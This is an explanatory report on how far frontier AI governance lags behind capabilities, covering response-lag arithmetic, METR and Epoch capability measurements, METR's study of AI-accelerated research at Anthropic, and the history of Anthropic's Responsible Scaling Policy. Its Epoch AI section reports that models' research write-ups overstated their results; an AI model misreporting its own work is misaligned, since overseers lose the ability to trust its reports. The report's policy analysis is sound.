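# How Well the Governance of Frontier AI Keeps Pace with Its Capabilities

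## What it means for governance to keep pace

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Unlike software made for one job, the same general-purpose model can draft a contract, write computer code and plan an experiment. A frontier model may be ordinary a year later, so a rule about frontier AI applies to a changing set of products.

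A governance mechanism is any standing arrangement that limits, checks or directs how those companies develop and use their models. Most mechanisms fall into three groups. Company processes are the policies a developer writes for itself, such as a safety framework, which is its published plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from its models. Employee voice covers the ways staff raise concerns about their employer, such as internal reports, whistleblowing and open letters. Formal regulation consists of statutes, agency rules and court orders that a state can enforce.

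The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, notes that the best AI systems become markedly more capable from one month to the next, whereas a major law usually takes years to get from first draft to taking effect. This compares AI progress with the slowest instrument of governance. A company can rewrite its own policy in weeks, but only legislation binds every company, including the unwilling ones.

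### The pacing problem and the dilemma of control

Law and other institutions tend to change more slowly than the technology they govern, a mismatch legal scholars call the pacing problem. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) used the phrase as the subtitle of their edited book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. In his chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) argued that the gap is widening because technology is accelerating while the law, if anything, is slowing down. Legislatures deadlock, courts take years over a case, and agencies must satisfy so many procedural demands before they issue a rule that lawyers speak of "ossified" rulemaking. As a result, some problems fall under outdated frameworks and others get no meaningful oversight.

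Workplace safety standards in the United States show how slow regulation can be. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) that the standards the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average. Individual standards took anywhere from 15 months to 19 years, though the same agency issued them all under the same statute. However, one expert in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey on the future of European AI governance, called the claim that regulation lags innovation "an old argument and not universally true".

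Faster lawmaking would not solve a second problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma after David Collingridge, the British scholar of technology policy who described it in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*), because firms and customers have built on the technology and have reasons to defend it. Even a legislature that could pass a law overnight would not know enough early on to justify it.

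The dilemma is real but not absolute. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control often lags and then catches up. Cars were eventually cleaned up, for example, but only after millions of dirty ones were on the roads. Regulators did best where the mechanism of harm was familiar, even if the product was new. They also did well with nuclear power and civil aviation, where competent organisations run a limited number of installations or standardised machines and build in several layers of protection. They did worse with newly identified mechanisms of harm and with diffuse, weakly defined capabilities. Catching up counts as success only if nothing sudden or irreversible happens in the meantime.

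Frontier AI has features of both the easy and the hard cases. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so there are few builders and regulators can find them. But the capabilities are very diffuse, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model. A company also cannot recall a model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run it, once it has published them. For these open-weight models, the late stage of Collingridge's dilemma, when a technology is hard to control, begins on the day of release.

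### Five steps and their sum

The complaint that governance is "too slow" is vague unless it specifies which part of the response was slow. Any governance response has five steps. Suppose a new model is far better than its predecessors at finding exploitable flaws in common software.

1. **Detecting.** Somebody notices the change, by testing the model or by seeing its effects.
2. **Assessing.** Somebody works out what it means: how much damage attackers could do with the model, and how much defenders would gain.
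3. **Deciding.** A body with authority chooses a measure, for example a duty to restrict access.
4. **Putting the measure in place.** The companies build the safeguards, and the responsible agency hires and trains its staff.
5. **Enforcing.** Somebody checks compliance and acts on breaches.

The response lag is the time from a change in capability or risk to a governance measure that takes effect on it. If the steps follow one another, it is their sum:

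response lag = detection + assessment + decision + putting in place + enforcement

Steps can overlap, which makes the total delay shorter than the sum of their durations. An institution can also settle in advance what it will do if a test comes back positive, and so make most of the decision before the change arrives.

Economists have long divided delay this way. The Brookings paper *Fiscal Monetary Activism* quotes a passage in which Milton Friedman distinguished the lag between the need for action and its recognition, between recognition and action, and between action and its effects. The finer division suits AI because different people are often responsible for different steps. A company's testers may detect a new ability months before any official has the information to assess it.

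Measuring lag also requires a rule for when it ends. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, a paper about robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, Liu (2026) proposes counting a response only if it changes a duty that authorities can enforce, opens an official review by a regulator or competition authority, starts a funded adjustment scheme, or gets practical help to the people affected. Announcements and early rounds of consultation do not count. This excludes much of what governments announce about AI, but the test is still more lenient than the definition of response lag above, because opening a review changes nothing yet for the company under review.

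The US rule on rear cameras in cars shows how one slow step can set the pace of the whole process. Reversing vehicles killed an average of 267 people a year in the United States, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014), the rule in which the federal road safety agency required a view of the area behind the vehicle, in practice a rear camera. Almost a third of the deaths involving light vehicles were of children under five. By the time Congress acted, the problem had been detected and much of the assessment was done. President George W. Bush signed the law ordering a rule on 28 February 2008, and the deadline was February 2011, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. The agency proposed a rule in 2010 but postponed the final version several times, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Finalizes Rule Requiring New Vehicles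 to Possess Rear Visibility Technology*. It published the rule in April 2014, with full compliance for new vehicles required from May 2018.

Replacing older vehicles accounts for more of the delay than the missed deadline, though the deadline is what looks like failure. The rule applies only to new vehicles, and NHTSA did not expect the whole fleet to have the equipment until about 2054.

| Stage | Dates | Approximate length |
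|---|---|---|
| Deciding on the rule | February 2008 to April 2014 | 6 years |
| Phasing it in for new vehicles | April 2014 to May 2018 | 4 years |
| Waiting for old vehicles to leave the road | 2018 to about 2054 | 36 years |

If the agency had issued its rule on the day the President signed the law, and everything else had gone at the same speed, full coverage would not have come until around 2048. Benefits start earlier and grow as new cars replace old ones. Manufacturers also began installing cameras before they had to. NHTSA projected that 73% of new vehicles would have cameras by 2018 even without the rule, but could not tell how much of that was due to the market and how much to manufacturers anticipating a rule under the law.

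With frontier AI, assessing and deciding probably take longer than putting a decision into effect. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, so replacing the old version may take days, whereas replacing old cars means waiting for them to wear out. Open-weight models are the exception, since old copies stay in use for as long as anyone wants them.

A shortcut therefore helps only if it bypasses the slow step. OSHA can issue emergency standards for urgent hazards without its usual procedure. GAO found that, as of 2012, OSHA had not issued one since 1983 because it had difficulty compiling the evidence the statute requires. The emergency power sped up the decision, but the slow step was assessing the hazard. The usual procedure also remained slow. According to a document from the Senate HELP Committee, which handles labour matters, a federal safety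 board recommended that OSHA regulate explosive dust. Two years later, with no rule in place, a sugar dust explosion at a refinery in Georgia killed 14 workers.

### Three ways to fall behind

The camera rule and the missing dust rule are cases of acting late, where people know about an existing hazard but the measure against it is not in force. Most complaints about AI governance are about this kind of delay, which response lag measures directly.

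An institution can also act on time but apply a rule that no longer fits. In 1958 the US Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or in test animals. Scientists then thought carcinogens were rare. They soon found that a large share of chemicals cause some cancer in animals at very high doses, and that most food contains traces of such substances, but the ban stayed as it was until 1996. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, see the same danger in detailed mandates for AI, which can fix early assumptions in law. The compute threshold, which places duties on a developer once training a model has used more than a set amount of computation, already fits less well than it did. As Bengio and colleagues point out, developers can now also improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer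 while it answers, and a threshold on training does not count that extra computation. The EU AI Act nearly went out of date before it became law, and its drafters had to add general-purpose models late in the process.

The remaining way for governance to fall behind is to have rules that nobody can check. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Bengio and colleagues found that, because incident reporting and monitoring are lacking, it is hard to judge how consistently companies carry out their risk management practices or how much those practices reduce risk. They also found no established way to validate a developer's decision, before release, that a risk is acceptable. Liu raises the related problem that authorities may respond quickly to every deployment they can see while reporting covers only a small share of those in use. When nobody can check a rule, enforcement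 cannot begin, so the response lag, counted in five steps, has not ended, even though the rule may look prompt on paper.

Making rules faster helps when they come too late, but it does not fix a rule that nobody can check, and it may well produce more rules that do not fit. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early risk entrenching measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

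A hurried regulator writing the camera rule might have accepted reversing sensors, an obvious and cheaper alternative. But in NHTSA's tests, drivers who heard a sensor's warning generally ignored it or paused for a moment and went on reversing. Extra mirrors did little better. A quick rule that allowed either would have saved hardly anyone, so the time spent on testing was useful. Not all of the delay was. After its 2010 proposal, the agency refined its cost estimates and several technical requirements, but it learned nothing that changed its general approach.

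Collingridge's answer to his dilemma was to make decisions easier to correct. Genus and Stirling explain that if knowledge about a technology arrives late, it is better to keep several technical options open, avoid depending on any one of them, and prefer choices that tolerate error. For governance, this means considering how long a mistaken measure would stay in force, as well as how fast a measure arrives. Correcting a mistaken rule involves the same five steps, which took decades in the case of the Delaney Clause.

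## How fast frontier AI is changing

The harm from a slow response depends on how far AI advances in the meantime. Researchers track this progress mainly with the time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a model can finish, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Both show rapid growth, but they are least precise for the newest models, which governments worry about most.

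### The time horizon

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it calculates the time horizon. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark automatically. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. It then gives a model six attempts at each task and fits a logistic curve, which slopes from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

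probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, b sets how sharply success falls off, and H is the time horizon, the value of t at which the model should succeed half the time.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people; AI agents usually finish them several times faster. The even odds of success at that length are an average across tasks, and the odds on individual tasks vary widely. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project, so someone who knows the code would probably finish a two-hour task sooner.

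METR originally found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026 it published a revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, which expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and showed a faster recent trend.

| Task set | Models released | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (METR rounds this to 7 months) |
| Original | since 2023 | 165 days |
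| Revised | since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| Revised | since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |

The second and third rows cover the same period and mostly the same models, so they differ largely because of the choice of tasks. METR says the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The 131-day figure has a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days.

The growth rate is still more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is too long by the same proportion, all the horizons shift together and the growth rate stays the same. A proportional error that grows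 with task length would change the growth rate, and ErnestScribbler could not rule that out because METR may have used more skilled people on the harder tasks.

### Why the newest models are hard to measure

To find the point where a model starts failing half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. By early 2026 it was running out of such tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quoted David Rein of METR as insisting that the organisation meant it when it called the result "extremely noisy". In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

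The obvious remedy is to use longer tasks, but someone has to measure how long they take people. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. Timing a week-long task means paying professionals for several week-long attempts, some of which will fail.

In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". It added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones to METR's tests. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the main results, citing The Information. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can finish is doubling roughly every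 3.6 months. Most of the figures for how long the new tasks take people are estimates.

Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations that its own staff could use, and the staff judged none of them good enough. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was rated "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links the gap to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Developers can apply it easily where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but not where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. There are too few judgement tasks so far to show how fast models are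 improving at them.

### One scale from many benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models, and most become useless quickly. If two models both score near zero, or both near 100%, the test cannot tell them apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, got round this by joining benchmarks together statistically. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI maintains. It estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty B for each benchmark at the same time, so that

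expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − B)))

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. Two models that never took the same test can still share a scale, because other models took tests in common with each of them.

In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. A week later, Epoch found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is about four months of progress. Because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, only differences between scores are meaningful, and a model at 174 is not twice as capable as one at 87.

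A merged index measures only the skills covered by its tests. When Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI capabilities, it found one on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress elsewhere might not have sped up. Even the two models at the top of the index fell short on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These limits are a reason for caution about proposals to tie legal duties to such a score.

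### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Any estimate of future speed depends on how far AI can automate the work of developing better AI. If each model helps to build the next one sooner, estimates based on past doubling times will be too slow. AI companies hold most of the evidence. The most detailed outside assessment so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November.

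METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR saw performance data for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the models or to Anthropic's systems.

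METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's own acceleration threshold is set at the same pace. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index, known as AECI. METR estimated that since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

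METR's weakest number is its guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence on AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought factors other than AI had contributed in late 2025. AI systems had not yet made major contributions on their own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

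Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. Midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

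### Other explanations for the speed-up

The public evidence fits more than one explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread by a pseudonymous author on the forum LessWrong, pointed out after METR's report that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index had also begun rising about twice as fast, in mid-to-late 2024. At that time, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused the speed-up. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, so its speed-up might be the same step a year later.

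This explanation also fits METR's lower figure for all developers combined. A late switch to a better training method would lead to a faster but steady pace, while AI doing more and more of the research would make the pace keep increasing. A year of scores is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

The shape of the curve is also disputed. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong user replotted METR's chart and found that a one-off jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fitted well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a single jump could explain the scores of public models alone, but not those of unreleased models. Both fits include some acceleration.

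In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who did not take part in the study, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If each supplied half of the earlier growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress has to triple for total progress to double. Cotra estimates that it has to become two to three times as fast. Algorithmic progress needs both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, it rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Because the easy ideas are running out, she thinks the figure needed today may be about ten.

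Informal polls of Anthropic staff produced estimates as high as 12, but METR gave them little weight because people had answered with little deliberation. In May, METR (2026) had criticised the sample size and framing of an earlier Anthropic survey, adding that its own research showed how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that for a fourfold gain, AI would have to be as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, at four times the speed, which it considers very unlikely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

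### What models can do on research tasks

Models look less capable in direct tests of research ability. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, that it had asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

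This counts against the idea that AI could soon keep research going at this pace without people. It is still consistent with METR's estimate, because models that cannot come up with a good method may still write the code for it and run the experiments, and METR also found that AI was not yet making the most important contributions by itself.

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the everyday research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March (*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI, November 2026). The success rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

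A success rate of 46% on such tasks suggests a 50% horizon of somewhat under three hours, compared with about a working week on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made a similar comparison at 80% success and found that horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Some gap is expected because real tasks are messier and depend on knowledge an outsider lacks. A constant gap would leave the doubling time unchanged, but Naam's more serious objection is that the gap has been widening. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the METR trend implied. If that continues, METR's doubling times overstate how fast AI is improving at ordinary work.

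### Time between releases

Governments and outside testers have to respond to particular models, which now come out within weeks of each other. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in late September 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, about six weeks apart. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by September and followed it with GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. On 18 November Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. At the start of the year, Cotra had found it notable that Opus 4.6 came only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

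AI companies release models too often for testers to keep up easily, though not every release is a large step and some are cheaper versions of existing models. Running METR's time-horizon tests on one model takes at least one to two weeks, and an August 2026 copy of its results page had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Opus 5.5 came out while METR was working inside Anthropic, and Fable 5.2 came out four days after METR published its findings. Release dates also understate the problem because companies use new models internally before releasing them to the public.

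### What a lag costs

If ability doubles every D months, then during a response lag of L months it grows by a factor of

growth = 2^(L/D)

With a doubling time of 4.3 months, horizons double about 4.2 times in 18 months (18/4.3) and so grow about 18-fold (2^4.2). If a government took 18 months to respond to a model with a one-hour horizon, there would be models with a horizon of about 18 hours by the time its measure took effect. The table uses METR's long-run doubling time, its January estimate for the period since 2023, and its November estimate.

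| Response lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks (one METR test run) | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| 11 weeks (METR's study at Anthropic) | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 18 months | 6 | 18 | 32 |

Which doubling time is right hardly matters for short lags. Growth during an 11-week review would be between 30% and 60%, which a cautious reviewer could cover with a safety margin. Over 18 months, projections from the three estimates differ by a factor of five, so anyone drafting a rule that takes that long has to guess both what models will be able to do and how fast that guess will go out of date.

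AI ability increases most in the last months of a long lag. At 4.3 months per doubling, it grows about sevenfold in 12 months and 18-fold in 18 months. Shortening an 18-month process to 12 months therefore takes a third less time but avoids about two thirds of the increase.

The formula assumes a constant doubling time. If the pace of growth doubled, D would halve and the growth factor would be squared, so a sixfold increase would become 36-fold. METR's finding can't be plugged directly into the formula because it concerns points on an index rather than time horizons, but it shows that the formula would underestimate growth if AI is speeding up its own development. Over very long periods, the formula gives numbers too large to take literally. Even at the slow rate, the seven years that US workplace safety standards have taken on average would allow 12 doublings. This is a factor of about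 4,000, enough to turn a time horizon of one working week into about 80 years of work.

Growth in time horizon also does not measure growth in danger. The measure is based mainly on software tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers, so it barely tests persuasion, biology or judgement. A 50% success rate is enough for an attacker who can try again, but far too low for running a power station unattended. The measure also excludes how many copies of a model are running, what they cost and who has access to them, all of which affect how much harm the model can do.

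Equal proportional increases in the time horizon are not equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming a fixed relation between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for models, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in the horizon was therefore easier to achieve than the curve suggests, and an 18-fold increase may be a much bigger change from one starting point than from another.

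## Company safety frameworks and their thresholds

A company's own safety framework could be the fastest instrument of AI governance, because the people who write the rules also see each new model first. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's commentary from the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have drawn on these frameworks. The RSP has the longest record, and Anthropic publicly logs changes to it.

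### How the original design worked

Under the original design, a company decides in advance what it will do if a model becomes dangerous. It first sets a capability threshold, which describes an ability that would call for better protection, such as giving someone with a basic science degree serious help in making a biological weapon. It then tests its models for that ability at regular intervals. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must apply safeguards matched to the danger. If they are not ready, it must hold back training or release until they are. Anthropic graded these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless measures were in place to keep the risk acceptable.

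The design was attractive in 2023 because people who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on what to do when it does. It also shortens the part of the response lag spent on deciding. But it works only if testers are fast enough to recognise a threshold before a model is well past it, and engineers are fast enough to finish the safeguards before a model that needs them arrives.

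The first RSP allowed for this with a sixfold "scaling buffer". Tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still a factor of six short of the threshold in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. The length of the warning depends on how fast effective compute grows:

warning time in years = ln(6) / ln(growth per year)

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses ninefold growth as an example of a normal pace. If that growth takes a year, the buffer lasts about ten months. At twice that pace, two years' worth of progress happens in one year, so growth is 81-fold and the buffer lasts about five months.

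Anthropic has built a major set of safeguards under this design once. On 15 October 2024 it described its plans for ASL-3, the level meant for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction. The plans included classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and tighter control over access to the model's weights. Anthropic put the safeguards into force on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It did so as a precaution, without having settled whether the model had reached the threshold. Work was already under way when Anthropic described the plans, so the safeguards took at least seven months to build. That fits within a ten-month warning but not a five-month one.

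Anthropic also never established that it had the ten months. It admitted in October 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one domain to show the sixfold buffer, because its techniques could not support confident predictions. It had relied instead on observation and "rough predictions", according to its public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

### Nine versions in under three years

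| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Thresholds, matching safeguards and a commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Six months between tests instead of three |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Two separate thresholds for AI research; a new one for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower security standard for threats from insiders |
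| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No implied commitment to pause; Risk Reports and a safety roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power for Anthropic's trustees over outside review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New wording of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Still the version in force on 2 December 2026 |

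Anthropic first revised its safety framework after 13 months, and the last four revisions came within 20 weeks of version 3.0. Judging by these dates alone, Anthropic can change its rules as fast as its models change.

Anthropic lengthened the interval between its tests from three months to six after its most recent round finished only three days late. Its staff had used the extra days to improve elicitation, the work of getting a model to show everything it can do, and Anthropic wanted to give them enough time for it. Some of the tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, and a test that misses a dangerous ability is worse than a late one. But Anthropic could instead have hired more testers or allowed itself a week's grace. At the rate METR measured in January 2026, models' time horizons grow 1.6-fold in three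 months and 2.6-fold in six.

Version 2.2 is harder to defend. The ASL-3 security standard had always excluded theft by a "highly sophisticated state-compromised insider". The new version excluded theft by all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision. The change took effect eight days before the ASL-3 safeguards did, so Anthropic narrowed the standard just before having to meet it.

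### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

With version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic stopped implying that it would halt development if it could not keep risks acceptable. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. It mainly argues that the danger depends on every developer, so if one pauses while the rest go on, the least careful companies set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence others. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

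Another argument against the old rules is that they gave Anthropic a reason not to announce that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could oblige the company to spend heavily or stop work. The public could then have ended up with a false picture of the risk.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, explained his reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He expected people to be upset at the move away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always reserved the right to drop key promises if other developers did not make similar ones. He also stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken, and argued that no one can yet meet the highest security standards the RSP had once pointed towards.

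Anthropic's promise to pause was conditional from the start. Williams and Freund traced the clause Karnofsky had in mind, which in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, made the clause much broader, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection.

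Many people had understood it differently. One critic commented on Karnofsky's post that, in almost every conversation about the RSP, Anthropic employees had described it as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The critic also noted that Karnofsky had written a report in favour of "if-then commitments" like those in the old RSP. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. Whatever the footnote said, anyone who joined the company or held off from calling for regulation because of that impression has a fair complaint.

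Williams and Freund at first disliked version 3.0 but came to prefer it to the earlier promise to pause. They had never thought a pause likely. They argued that if Anthropic kept the promise, it would either honour it and fall behind, or use the escape clause and be tempted to argue that its models added little to the danger even when they added a lot. They preferred that Anthropic give up the promise openly and accept new reporting duties. They still thought that the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might drop their own commitments without adding the reporting.

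The collective action argument explains the end of the pause better than some of the other changes. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" for any model that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. This document had to identify the main risks from a model with goals of its own and explain how the company had dealt with them. Version 3.0 turned this duty into a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic could have kept the duty alone, because writing the document takes staff time but does not let any competitor get ahead. Williams and Freund similarly list promises Anthropic could have added with little effort, such as requiring board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. It is harder to say the same of protection against theft by a hostile state, which also became a recommendation, because such protection is expensive and may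 well slow a company's research.

### Risk Reports

The main addition is the Risk Report, in which Anthropic assesses the overall risk from its models every three to six months and explains why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. A system card, the document that accompanies a new model, mostly covers that model's test results. A Risk Report must also explain how abilities, dangers and safeguards relate to each other, and include some models that Anthropic uses only internally. At the same time, Anthropic introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic grades itself on these goals but does not consider them hard commitments.

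Anthropic's specialists draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision and then send the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and the directors they elect will form a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). If the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much the same risk, the board and the trust must approve it too. At least 200 employees receive the full text. The public receives a redacted version, and Anthropic has to disclose each redaction.

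Outside review is required only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the redactions keep readers from judging the conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report. METR reviewed parts of that report anyway.

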